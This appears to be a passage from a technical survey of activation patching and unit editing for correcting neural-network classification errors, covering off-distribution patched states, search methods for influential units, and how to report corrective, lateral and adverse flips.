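The simplest safeguard is to keep each value within the unit's range on natural inputs. This rejects (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), because $h_4$ is never negative on natural inputs. Copying the value from a real donor is stricter, since the unit has actually taken that value. Neither method checks whether the value has occurred together with the other units' values. If an experimenter takes the class-A state (1, 0, 1, 0) and patches in $h_2$ from the other class-A state, the result is (1, 1, 1, 0). Every value comes from a real class-A state, but $r_3$ is now on, and the score is 2.

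Grant and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius $r$. If we combine the first coordinate of the rightmost state with the second coordinate of the top state, we get a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Exchanging coordinates between natural states is guaranteed to stay within the natural region only if that region is a box aligned with the units' axes. Using a separate range for each unit assumes such a box. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in language models, and in each the edited states lay further from the natural states than natural states lay from each other. They note that this does not make the conclusions of those methods wrong.

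A check on combinations is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

Here $a$ is the edited state, $\mu$ is the mean of the natural states, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. For one unit, $D$ is the number of standard deviations between $a$ and the mean. For several units, $D$ also rises when individually ordinary values form an unusual combination, for example when two units normally increase together but one is high and the other is low.

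Nadaf's library flags patched states whose distance $D$ is above 2, then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in score and pernicious otherwise. That rule would be hard to apply to corrections, because an edit that reverses a prediction usually has a large effect whichever pathway it acts through. The cut-off is also too low for large layers. If activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 5% of natural states exceed 2 with one unit and about 95% with ten. In the 4,096-dimensional layers that Nadaf examined, a typical natural state would have a distance of about 64. It would be better to base the cut-off on the distances of held-out natural inputs. The covariance matrix also has to be invertible, which requires more inputs than units. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation and reports no experiment with it.

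On the small network, the distance check and the range limit fail on different states. The distances below use the four natural states and omit $h_3$, which never varies.

| State | How it arises | Score for A | Third ReLU unit | Within each unit's range | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four natural states | Natural input | 0 to 0.5 | Off | Yes | 1.73 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | Class B plus mean difference | 0.5 | On | No | 1.73 |
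| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | Class B plus mean difference | 0.25 | Off | Yes | 1.73 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | Class A with a class-A donor | 2 | On | Yes | 3.32 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | Mean of class A | 0 | Off | Yes | 1.00 |

The distance check flags the donor patch that the range limit allows. But it passes the state the objection is about, because that state is no further from the mean than the natural states are. $D$ depends only on means and covariances, and sets of states can match on both while differing in ways that affect a ReLU's output.

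The last row shows that the network can misclassify a class's mean. The mean of class A scores zero, so the network assigns it to class B. This also weakens another of Grant and colleagues' tests, which moves an edited state to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A states. For (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) the nearest average is the class mean, so the flip disappears, and they take this to confirm that the flip depended on the unnatural state. But every other weighted average of the two class-A states scores above zero. The same projection also undoes the flip through $r_1$, an ordinary unit.

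Grant and colleagues also suggest a more direct check, which is to see which ReLU units become active after the edit. In the small network, this check flags both states that use $r_3$ and passes the others. In a full-size classifier, the experimenter would need to record every later unit on many natural inputs, and a pattern absent from those records would still not prove that the correction was misleading.

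Another option is to train the intervention to keep edited states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this in a synthetic ten-class task, for a method that learns which directions to overwrite. The distance between edited and natural states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99% of interventions still had the intended effect. They caution that smaller distances reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

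### Flips that land near real examples

Another way to judge a flip is by how close the edited state ends to real examples of the target class. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, sort attempts to change a prediction into three outcomes. In a *supported flip*, the label changes and the edited state ends close to such examples. In an *unsupported flip*, the label changes but few such examples are nearby. In the third outcome, the label doesn't change within the allowed distance and number of steps. They measure support by the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the target class, so a smaller distance means more support.

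The search covers the whole embedding, the activations that feed into a linear decision layer, rather than one unit. Each step raises the logit of the target class. Because the decision layer is linear, every step moves along the target class's weights and changes every activation on which that class has a nonzero weight. The study does not single out misclassified samples, and the target is always the runner-up class, even when that is not the true class. For a sample whose true class ranks third, the search would target another wrong label.

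Across image, text and combined datasets, the models that flipped most often also tended to have the most supported flips. Chest X-rays had more failures and fewer supported flips than the other datasets. The paper does not give the distance at which a flip stops counting as supported, so it is hard to judge how strict the distinction is.

How often flips occur depends heavily on the decision layer. Gemou and colleagues retrained only that layer several times on identical embeddings from one pair of image and text encoders. Accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points, but the share of samples the search could flip varied by 59 points. A value that corrects a sample under one decision layer may therefore fail under another with similar accuracy.

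Support is also easier to achieve by editing a whole embedding than by editing a single unit. An optimiser that can change every activation can move the embedding towards real examples of the target class. An edit to one unit leaves the others unchanged, so even an ordinary value may leave the sample as far from those examples as before. Even if an embedding is supported, there may be no plausible image that would produce it, as Gemou and colleagues acknowledge.

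### Editing a unit only within a range

A unit that responds to several concepts poses a different problem, since any replacement value affects all of them. Haider and colleagues propose *NeuronLens*, which edits a unit only when its activation falls within the range typical of one class. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activations on that class, the range is

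$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\; \mu + 2.5\sigma].$$

Activations inside the range are set to zero, and activations outside it don't change. Haider and colleagues tested this by erasing one class at a time from language models that classify text. They changed 50% of the units in a late layer of GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on news stories (AG-News) and encyclopedia articles (DBPedia-14).

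| Model and dataset | Zero always: erased class | Zero always: other classes | Zero in range: erased class | Zero in range: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Limiting the edit to a range erased the chosen class almost as well as always setting the units to zero, and it did less harm to the other classes. It also held Llama's perplexity to about 8, compared with 11.6 to 12.8 without the range. GPT-2 did worse with the range on the news stories, where its average confidence on the other classes fell by 22.3 points with the range and by 16.3 without it. The losses for Llama are still severe, so the ranges separate the classes only partly.

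The likely reason is that the classes' activations overlap. A range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean covers almost 99% of a Gaussian distribution. If two classes have equally wide distributions with means one standard deviation apart, the range for one also covers 93% of the other. On a dataset of emotions, Haider and colleagues found that classes overlapped by more than 75% in 42% of their comparisons in Llama, though they describe the overlap as limited. A narrower range would erase less of the other classes, but also less of the chosen one.

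Haider and colleagues did not try to correct errors, but an experimenter could apply their method to a misclassified sample by using the activation range of the wrongly predicted class. If the unit's activation were inside that range, the edit would set it to zero, as ordinary ablation does, with the same risk of putting the network in an off-distribution state. The range would matter only if the experimenter applied the same edit to other samples, some of which it would leave unchanged.

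## Finding the units whose change corrects an error

After choosing a rule for the replacement value, an experimenter has to find which units to overwrite. A classifier can have thousands of units, and most have almost no effect on any one error. Researchers have used four kinds of search, which differ in how much computing they take and in what they need besides the misclassified sample.

| Search | What it needs | What it returns | Cost for one error |
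|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep over all units | A replacement value for each unit | The measured effect of every unit | One forward pass per unit |
| Gradient ranking | A donor input | An estimated effect for every unit | Two forward passes and one backward pass, plus one forward pass for each unit the experimenter confirms |
| Optimised vector | The true label | A change to a whole layer, with a few large entries | Many small steps, each through the decision layer only |
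| On/off comparison | Many correctly classified inputs of the true class | Units that are on where the class usually has them off, or the reverse | One forward pass, after a one-off search for the class's patterns |

### Trying every unit

The most thorough search overwrites each unit in turn, runs the rest of the network and records the new logits. Rathi and Yu did this in a Stanford student project, using 256 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they chose a wrong label at random and computed faint noise that pushed GoogLeNet towards it. The network classified none of the 256 altered copies correctly. For every filter in every convolutional layer, they ran the altered copy again, replacing that filter's activation map with the one from the unaltered photograph. GoogLeNet has several thousand filters, so the sweep took more than a million forward passes. Rathi and Yu say they stopped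 at 256 photographs because of the computation required.

They scored each filter by the gap $g$ between the logit of the original class and the logit of the label that the noise targeted:

$$e = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{altered}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{altered}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the patch left the gap unchanged, and 1 means it restored the gap completely. In one example, the average effect across all filters was 0.002, but one filter near the end of the network reached 0.208. Over the whole sample, the best filter's effect was on average 0.200 above the mean.

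That is a large effect for one filter, but usually too small to correct the prediction. The original class overtakes the target only when

$$e > \frac{-g_{\text{altered}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{altered}}}.$$

If the gap is +10 on the clean photograph and −10 on the altered copy, the threshold is 0.5, and an effect of 0.20 only brings the gap to −6. An effect of 0.20 is enough only if the original class's lead on the clean photograph is more than four times the target's lead on the altered copy. In the wooden-spoon example, GoogLeNet gave "ox" a probability of 99.94% on the altered copy, which puts "ox" at least 7.4 logits ahead of "wooden spoon". "Wooden spoon" would have needed a lead of almost 30 logits on the clean photograph. Even with that lead, a third class could win.

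Rathi and Yu write that patching single filters or groups of filters can recover the original prediction, but don't count how many predictions a single filter restored. Patching a group restored the "wooden spoon" prediction. To find such groups, they started with the whole network, patched connected filters one at a time from the clean run, and dropped those with an effect below 0.1. Most of the resulting groups had two or three filters, and the largest had 11. The groups' average effect was 0.261, about half the threshold for equal and opposite gaps.

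Rathi and Yu took the best filter for each altered image and adjusted the pixels until the filter's activation was close to its value for the unaltered image. GoogLeNet classified 21.86% of these new images correctly. This percentage does not measure how often overwriting one filter's activation corrects an error, because adjusting the pixels changes activations throughout the network. A correction rate would also have to account for the 66 photographs that the network misclassified even unaltered.

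The best filter varied between photographs, with 184 different filters ranking first across the 256 photographs. When Rathi and Yu used one photograph with 256 different target labels, 54 filters ranked first, and when they used 256 photographs with one target label, 87 did. Both the original image and the target label seem to affect which filter is best, so the best unit for correcting one error may not be the best for another.

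Of the 256 winning filters, 254 were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu conclude that the early layers process clean and altered images similarly and that the attack exploits later ones, but the sweep doesn't establish this. Restoring all 64 filters of the first layer would restore the entire clean run, because everything after that layer depends on its output. The difference between the two images must therefore already exist in the first layer, spread over many filters. A search that changes one filter at a time will find only small effects there.

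An exhaustive search of the last hidden layer takes almost no computation, because a single forward pass gives the activations and logits, and the inequalities then determine which values of each unit correct the sample.

### Narrowing the search to a layer

An experimenter can also test whole stages of the network before looking at single units. Dikmen tested seven places in his speech classifier, replacing the entire output of one stage at a time with its clean value. Repeating this for 25,820 alterations that had changed the predicted word took 180,740 forward passes. Some of the seven places were positive controls, such as the network's first stage, where a clean replacement ought to restore the original prediction. If a control fails, the patching code probably has a fault.

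Natural errors have no clean run whose activations could be copied, so *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses the image-and-text model CLIP as a reference instead. A ResNet-18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of them correctly. The method attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the feature extractor and 84 to the decision layer.

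Searching the earlier layers for units with unusual values makes sense when the error is in the feature extractor. When the error is in the decision layer, the activations may be ordinary for the true class, and an edit that corrects the sample may only be compensating for poor weights. However, the division into these two types of error depends on CLIP's accuracy, and it leaves out the 18 images that CLIP also misclassified.

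### Ranking units by gradient

Gradient ranking replaces most of a sweep's forward passes with an estimate. The experimenter runs the misclassified sample and a donor, computes the gradient of the margin $m$ on the misclassified sample, and gives each unit the score

$$\hat{\Delta}_k = (a_k^{\text{donor}} - a_k)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_k}.$$

A unit scores highly only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the margin is sensitive to it. The experimenter then patches the highest-scoring units and checks the effect, a step *AtP* calls verification.

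The three-class example shows why verification matters and why it should cover more than the top-ranked unit. Suppose a correctly classified donor from class A has activations (0.5, 1.4, 0.8). The leading rival on the misclassified sample is B, so the gradient of the margin is A's weight minus B's, or −1, 1.5 and 0 for the three units. The donor's activations differ from the sample's by −1.5, 0.9 and −0.2, which gives scores of 1.5, 1.35 and 0. The margin is −1.25, so units 1 and 2 both appear able to correct the error, and unit 1 ranks first. But patching unit 1 gives logits of 2.25 for A, 2 for B and 3.1 for C, so the network predicts C. Patching unit 2 gives 4.8, 4.7 and 4.3, so the network correctly predicts A.

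*AtP* ranks components by the absolute size of their scores because its goal is to find everything that affects a behaviour. In a search for corrections, the sign also matters, because copying the donor's value into a unit with a large negative score would make the margin worse.

Verification removes false positives by testing each shortlisted unit's real effect, but it can't recover a unit that was left off the shortlist. *AtP* describes how this can happen when a unit affects the output by two routes that almost cancel. Suppose a patch adds 10 to the score directly and takes away 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the second route by 10%, the estimate is 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. The paper proposes recomputing the gradients with one later layer blocked at a time and averaging the absolute estimates, which requires one extra backward pass per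 layer.

The right length for the shortlist depends on how accurate the estimates are. On one task with the language model GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found that the five attention heads with the highest gradient estimates overlapped by 70.1% with the five with the largest true effects. On another GPT-2 task, a list of 20 heads included 95% of the true top 20. Testing a long shortlist takes little computation compared with a full sweep, and these results suggest that it will include most of the important components, at least in language models.

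*AtP* also includes a check for units the shortlist has missed. The experimenter patches random groups of the remaining units and, for each unit, compares the groups that contain it with those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any unit left out. The check assumes that the effects of different units roughly add up. Because it uses real interventions, it also works in ReLU networks, where corrections based on curvature do not.

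The search also depends on whether the gradient is taken with respect to a unit's input or its output. If a ReLU unit is off, the gradient with respect to its input is zero, so a search that uses it would never select that unit to be switched on. The gradient with respect to the unit's output can still be large. *AtP* measures neurons after their nonlinear step because the model's response is closer to linear there.

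### Optimising a change to the whole layer

Sweeps and gradient rankings consider one unit at a time. *NeuroInspect*, the method of Ju and colleagues, instead looks for a change to the whole last hidden layer and then picks out the units that changed most. It adds a vector $\omega$, which starts at zero, to the activations $a$ of a misclassified image, and adjusts it to minimise

$$-\log p_y(a + \omega) + 0.1 \sum_k |\omega_k| + 0.01 \sum_k \omega_k^2.$$

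The first term is the *cross-entropy*, which falls as the true class's probability rises. The second is an *L1 penalty*, which tends to keep most entries at exactly zero, and the third is an *L2 penalty*, which discourages large entries. Ju and colleagues print the L2 term without a square but call the combination an elastic net, which normally squares that term.

A positive entry in $\omega$ means the unit's activation was *insufficient* for the true class, and a negative entry means it was *excessive*. The method takes the five top-ranked units for each error, then counts how often each unit appears across all the errors in one class. Ju and colleagues examined units that appeared for at least 3% of the errors, using generated pictures of what each unit responds to.

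To see what the vector responds to, consider the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to one activation:

$$\sum_c p_c\,w_{c,k} - w_{y,k}.$$

The gradient for a unit is the average of all the classes' weights on that unit, with each class counted in proportion to its probability, minus the true class's weight. In the three-class example the gradients are 0.51, −1.12 and 0.37, so the search starts by lowering units 1 and 3 and raising unit 2. All three gradients are larger in magnitude than the L1 penalty of 0.1, so the penalty doesn't keep any unit's change at zero.

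Unit 3 therefore begins as an excessive unit, even though changing it cannot close the gap between A and B. Lowering its activation still raises A's probability, and the cross-entropy depends only on that probability.

The penalties remove some of this as the search continues. At the minimum, the vector is about (0, 2.66, −0.18), so unit 1 has dropped out but unit 3 has not. (Without the square in the L2 penalty, unit 3 drops out too, and unit 2 rises by about 3.1.) Raising unit 2 by 0.84 is enough to make A the predicted class, but the search raises it by 2.66 because a more confident prediction lowers the cross-entropy even after the label is right.

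The loss also does not guarantee a correction. If every weight in the example were 20 times smaller and every activation 20 times larger, the logits would be the same, but the three gradients would be about 0.03, −0.06 and 0.02. All three are smaller in magnitude than the L1 penalty, so the vector would stay at zero and the sample would remain misclassified. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.01 can therefore have a strong effect in one network and a weak effect in another. Ju and colleagues describe the vectors as changing the prediction to the correct class, but they do not report how often this happened or how often changing only the top five units was enough. Their accuracy results come from retraining the decision layer.

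The term "excessive" is also somewhat misleading, because the gradient contains the unit's weights and the class probabilities but does not include a comparison with the unit's usual activation. A unit already at zero can count as excessive, and the vector then gives it a negative value, which a ReLU cannot produce.

For the same reason, some recurrence is likely whatever the images contain. If a network repeatedly confuses one class with the same other class, the same units will tend to rank highly, because the weights are fixed and the probabilities will be similar each time. The 3% cut-off is also low for small classes, since a single appearance is enough when there are 33 errors or fewer.

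In *NeuroInspect*, a person makes the final choice of units. For a network trained on Waterbirds, Ju and colleagues looked at pictures for 30 of the 2,048 units and chose six that seemed to represent water or forest. For two datasets of flowers and food, they picked three units from the top 30. One of the flower units responded to watermarks, which appeared in photographs of sweet peas. This is a plausible source of error that would be hard to guess from the weights alone, and the reason to suspect the unit is its picture rather than its rank.

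Comparing the chosen units with random ones is a useful check on selections like these. *NeurFlow* (2025) did this for groups of flower-related neurons that influenced a network's predictions of "bee". Masking the groups changed the probabilities drastically and the network no longer predicted "bee", whereas masking random neurons made almost no difference. This shows that the search found influential units. The test is not demanding, however, because most random units have little effect on any given prediction, and a network can stop predicting "bee" without predicting the correct label.

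### Comparing on/off patterns

The fourth search looks for units that behave differently on the misclassified input than on correctly classified ones. In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) apply it to a layer of ReLU units near the output. They record which units are on or off for many training inputs, then use decision trees to find on/off patterns shared by inputs that the network correctly assigns to a class. A pattern usually specifies only some of the units. For a misclassified input, they take the pattern that covers the most inputs of its true class and treat as suspect any unit whose state differs from the one the pattern specifies.

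Their own small example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and two classes. For the correctly classified inputs of class 0, the second layer is always (off, on). On the misclassified input (1.5, 2), which belongs to class 0, it is (on, on), so the first unit of that layer is the suspect. Its activation is 0.875, and both classes have a score of 12.69, a tie that the network resolves in favour of class 1. Setting the unit to zero gives scores of 14 and 10.5 and corrects the error. (The paper prints 13.3 for the first score, but its weights give 14.)

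Because the scores were tied, lowering the unit's activation by any amount would also have corrected the input's classification. The pattern requires the unit to switch off completely, which is a much larger change than necessary.

Usman and colleagues use a constraint solver to find small changes to the incoming weights, rather than overwriting the activation. These changes turn the suspect unit off for the misclassified input while keeping the correctly classified inputs in the pattern. In the example, the solver changes one weight from −1.5 to −1.9. They then introduce another input, (0.6, 1), which belongs to class 1 but which the repaired network assigns to class 0. With the paper's original weights, this input scores 6.93 for class 1 and 5.13 for class 0, so the repair caused the error. An activation edit on the first input would not have affected the second.

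The on/off comparison can't explain the new error, because both units are on, as they are for a similar input that the network classifies correctly. Usman and colleagues acknowledge this and turn to the output weights instead. Yet an activation edit would work here too. Raising the first unit's activation from 0.33 to above 0.40 would make the network predict class 1. The comparison misses this because it records only whether a unit is on, and this unit is on but too weakly.

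In networks trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the comparison produced between 1 and 10 suspect units out of 100 to 512. This is a manageable shortlist, but the patterns used to produce it covered, on average, only 1,013 to 2,502 of the around 6,000 training inputs per class. Many correctly classified inputs must therefore also differ from the pattern, so a difference is not in itself a sign of an error. The experimenter would need to know how often correct inputs differ from the pattern at the same unit.

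Repairs based on these suspects raised accuracy on ordinary test images by at most 0.20 percentage points. On digits with a small white square that an attacker had trained the network to read as "7", they raised accuracy by 1.81 points from a base of 10.38%, while repairs to the output layer raised it by 45.56 points. These repairs changed weights and had to work on many inputs at once, so the results are weak evidence of how often overwriting a suspect's activation would correct a single sample. They do suggest that the on/off pattern misses much of what goes wrong. Solving the constraints took less than a minute per class, but generating them took between 15 minutes and an hour.

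Solving for a change also works with activations, and the problem is simpler in the last hidden layer. The experimenter can look for the smallest total change in activation that satisfies the inequalities putting the true class ahead of every rival. This is a linear program with one unknown per unit. In the three-class example, the solution raises unit 2 by just over 0.833 and leaves the other two unchanged. Unlike the optimised vector, it does not use unit 3 and makes only the change needed for A to win. The experimenter can also constrain each unit to its range on natural inputs. If the program then has no solution, no combination of values within those ranges corrects the sample.

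## Telling a corrected prediction from a shifted probability

An intervention on a misclassified sample changes every class's logit. An experimenter can judge the result by the true class's logit, its probability, its margin over the highest-scoring other class, or the predicted label alone, and some of these can improve while others don't. In the three-class example, zeroing unit 1 lowers A's logit, raises A's probability and changes the label, but the new label is also wrong.

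### What each number leaves out

| Readout | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| True-class logit | The raw score of the correct class | Changes in the other classes' scores |
| True-class probability | The correct class's share after softmax | Which rival lost ground, and whether one is still ahead |
| Margin | The correct class's logit minus the highest other logit | Whether a different rival now leads |
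| Confidence in the original prediction | The probability of the class the network first chose | Which class gained the lost probability |
| Flip rate | The share of samples whose label changes | Near misses, and whether the new label is correct |
| Corrective flip rate | The share of misclassified samples that become correct | Near misses, and damage to other samples |

The true class's logit is hard to interpret by itself. If an edit raises every logit by 2, the probabilities and the label stay the same. An edit can also correct an error without raising the true class's logit. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes patches that correct the answer to a four-option question by lowering the logits of the wrong options. It therefore reports both whether the right answer has the highest logit and how far that logit moved relative to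 the mean of all four. The second measure catches these cases, but to be chosen, the right answer must exceed the leading wrong answer, not the mean. If the logits of those two answers rise by 1 while the other two fall by 1, the right answer rises by 1 relative to the mean, but the gap between it and the leading wrong answer stays the same.

A probability can rise just because a third class lost ground, as it did when unit 3 was set to zero in the three-class example. To check for this, an experimenter can divide the true class's probability by that of the wrongly predicted class $p$:

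$$\frac{p_y}{p_p} = e^{z_y - z_p}.$$

The other classes cancel out, so the ratio rises only if the true class gains on the wrongly predicted one.

No fixed probability threshold separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. A class with a probability above 50% is always the prediction, but a class at 49% can rank below another, and with 1,000 classes the predicted class can in principle have little more than 0.1%.

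The same change in margin also changes the probability more near the decision boundary. When only two classes have non-negligible probability, the true class's probability is approximately $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. Raising the margin from −6 to −5 adds 0.4 percentage points, while raising it from −1 to 0 adds 23. *How to use and interpret activation patching* shows this effect in a language model, where a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appears as a jump in probability.

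The choice of readout can therefore change which parts of a network look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how strongly patching effects concentrated on one word of a prompt. The ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

Probabilities are still worth recording. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses them alongside logits in a study of multiple-choice questions. Logits reveal components that push an answer down, which probabilities can hide because an unlikely answer's probability is already close to zero. Probabilities distinguish a change to one answer from a shift in all the scores, and they allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales.

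The margin ignores shifts common to all classes, but its scale also varies between networks. One solution is to divide the change by the starting margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for language models that begin with the right answer, so a value of 1 means the margin has reached zero and a higher value means the answer has flipped. For a misclassified sample, the equivalent is the share of the deficit that the edit closes:

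$$r = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}}{-m_{\text{before}}}.$$

An edit that closes half the deficit has $r = 0.5$, and one that corrects the sample has $r > 1$. These readings hold only if $m_{\text{after}}$ is computed against the rival class that scores highest after the edit. The ratio becomes very large when the original deficit is tiny. For example, a margin that rises from −0.01 to 0.09 gives $r = 10$. A few borderline samples can therefore dominate an average of $r$, so the experimenter should report the margins too.

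### What a count of flips favours

Counting flipped predictions treats an edit that closes 95% of the gap between the predicted class and the correct one the same as an edit that has no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that such all-or-nothing measures can make important components look irrelevant, because none of them crosses the threshold alone. It recommends continuous measures for exploration and considers accuracy suitable for confirming a result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports both the fractional change in logit difference and the share of predictions that flipped, and argues that the first is the better measure of a patch's success. When correcting a sample, the margin is more useful for finding which units to edit, but the edit has corrected the sample only if the prediction flips.

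Samples that start close to the boundary also flip more easily, which affects flip counts. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) copied activations from AI-written texts into a classifier's runs on human-written ones, changing fewer than 1% of the 9,216 neurons that the classifier reads. The label flipped in 8.15% of cases for one text generator, Cohere, and 1.07% for another, LLaMA. Before patching, the classifier was already less reliable on Cohere (90.5%) than on LLaMA (98.6%). The paper attributes the difference in flips to distance from the boundary, so the higher rate does not mean that the patched neurons matter more for Cohere.

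Some flips have margins so small that rounding determines the label. Many language models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which logits between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of one eighth, so exact ties are common. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* does not count ties as flips. Dikmen reran all 25,820 input alterations that had changed his speech classifier's label, using a CPU instead of a GPU, and 25 returned to the original label. That is a small share, but an experimenter who reports one striking correction should give the margin after the flip.

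The size of the change inside the network cannot replace any of these readouts. In Dikmen's network, how much an alteration changed the final block's activations was almost unrelated to how far the margin moved (the median within-recording rank correlation was 0.05).

### Corrective, lateral and adverse flips

Dikmen sorts label changes by whether the network was right before and after. An experimenter can apply the same categories to activation edits and use the margin to sort the misclassified samples whose label does not change.

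| Before the edit | After the edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Corrective flip |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | Lateral flip |
| Wrong | The same wrong label, higher margin | Shift towards the true class |
| Wrong | The same wrong label, lower margin | Shift away from the true class |
| Correct | Wrong | Adverse flip |
| Correct | Correct | No flip, though the margin may have changed |

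A lateral flip can still bring the true class closer to being predicted. Zeroing unit 1, for example, reduces A's deficit from 1.25 to 1. The margin is therefore worth recording for lateral flips as well.

A single flip rate counts corrective and adverse label changes together. Dikmen tested 725,070 tiny alterations of 100 recordings, each of which moved one count of sound activity into a neighbouring 5-millisecond slot. The predicted label changed in 3.56% of cases. Of those 25,820 flips, 9,031 (35%) were corrective, 11,632 were lateral and 5,157 were adverse.

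Overall accuracy also hides the harm, because corrective flips cancel out adverse ones. Across all the alterations, accuracy rose by 0.53 percentage points, even though 13 of the 84 recordings that the network had originally classified correctly became misclassified under at least one alteration.

### Dividing by the right number

Only a misclassified sample can have a corrective flip, and only a correctly classified one can have an adverse flip. The two rates therefore need different denominators:

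$$C = \frac{\text{wrong to correct}}{\text{initially wrong}}, \qquad A = \frac{\text{correct to wrong}}{\text{initially correct}}.$$

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) study language models that do their intermediate reasoning in hidden states instead of words. They replaced all of these states with zeros while the models answered maths questions with two possible answers. At the final checkpoint, this corrected 18.0% of the wrong answers and made 8.1% of the right ones wrong.

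The intervention might seem to do more good than harm, but its effect on accuracy also depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = (1-\text{accuracy})\,C - \text{accuracy}\times A.$$

At these two rates, the intervention lowers accuracy for any model that starts above 69%. At the model's validation accuracy of 86.8%, zeroing the states would correct about 24 wrong answers in every 1,000 questions and make about 70 correct answers wrong.

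Corrective rates also depend on the number of classes. With two options, any change to a wrong answer corrects it, and choosing at random would correct half the errors. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, a misclassified photograph has 998 other wrong labels, so an 18% corrective rate would be more impressive there than on these questions. The result also comes from replacing every reasoning state at once, so it doesn't show what changing a single unit could correct.

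A higher corrective rate can come with proportionally more damage, as it did when *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* applied the same kind of concept edit to ImageNet and to CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and net gains.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Errors corrected | Correct predictions changed | Corrections per adverse flip |
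|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.74% to 87.06% | 41.08% (about 3,750) | 2.67% (about 1,090) | 3.4 |
| CUB | 76.46% to 83.16% | 60.67% (about 830) | 9.92% (about 440) | 1.9 |

The edit corrected a larger share of errors on the bird photographs, and accuracy rose more. But it turned roughly one correct prediction into an error for every two errors it corrected.

The choice of denominator also makes a large difference in the speech experiment. Corrective flips were 1.25% of all the alterations Dikmen tested, but 9.3% of the 96,899 alterations that involved recordings the network had misclassified. The adverse rate, calculated over the other 628,171 alterations, was 0.82%.

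Counting recordings instead of attempts gives a different figure. Of the 16 misclassified recordings, 9 (56%) were corrected by at least one alteration. Each recording had more than 7,000 alterations on average, so even a rare correction had many chances to occur. The same is true when an experimenter tries all 2,048 units in a layer on every error. In a single experiment, 56% of the errors could have at least one successful edit while 9% of all edits succeeded, so a report should give both percentages and the number of attempts.

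Pooling attempts also gives more weight to samples that produce many flips. Two recordings accounted for 68% of the adverse flips. Dikmen also calculates a rate for each recording and averages these rates, so that each recording counts equally.

### A lower margin without a flip

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports all the readouts except a separate corrective rate. Its ConvNeXt classifier sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% test accuracy. The study examined eight sparse-autoencoder features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear or cabin windows. For each feature, it used the 50 image patches that activated the feature most strongly.

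The study compared suppressing a feature inside the network with blurring the corresponding part of the photograph. The values below are averages over the eight features.

| Intervention | Drop in true-class logit | Drop in margin | Drop in true-class probability | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.007 | Below 0.001 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.113 | Below 0.001 | 0% |
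| Blur the feature's patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 0.020 | 1.5% |
| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 4.909 | 0.321 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 1.106 | 0.060 | 4.5% |

Suppressing a feature had no visible effect on prediction flips or probabilities. Suppressing it at every position did change the margin slightly, while suppressing random features changed the margin by only 0.001. Blurring the larger region lowered the margin 43 times as much as suppressing the feature everywhere, but it also altered many other activations. The blur results are evidence that the region affects the classifier's output, and the suppression results suggest that no single feature carries most of the information the classifier uses from that region.

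Results for individual features show why the logit and the margin are not interchangeable. Suppressing a feature for airliner windows lowered the true-class logit by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, because the best rival's logit fell almost as much. Suppressing a feature for the landing gear of the Boeing 737 lowered the true-class logit by about the same amount, 0.073, but lowered the margin by 0.114, because the best rival's logit rose.

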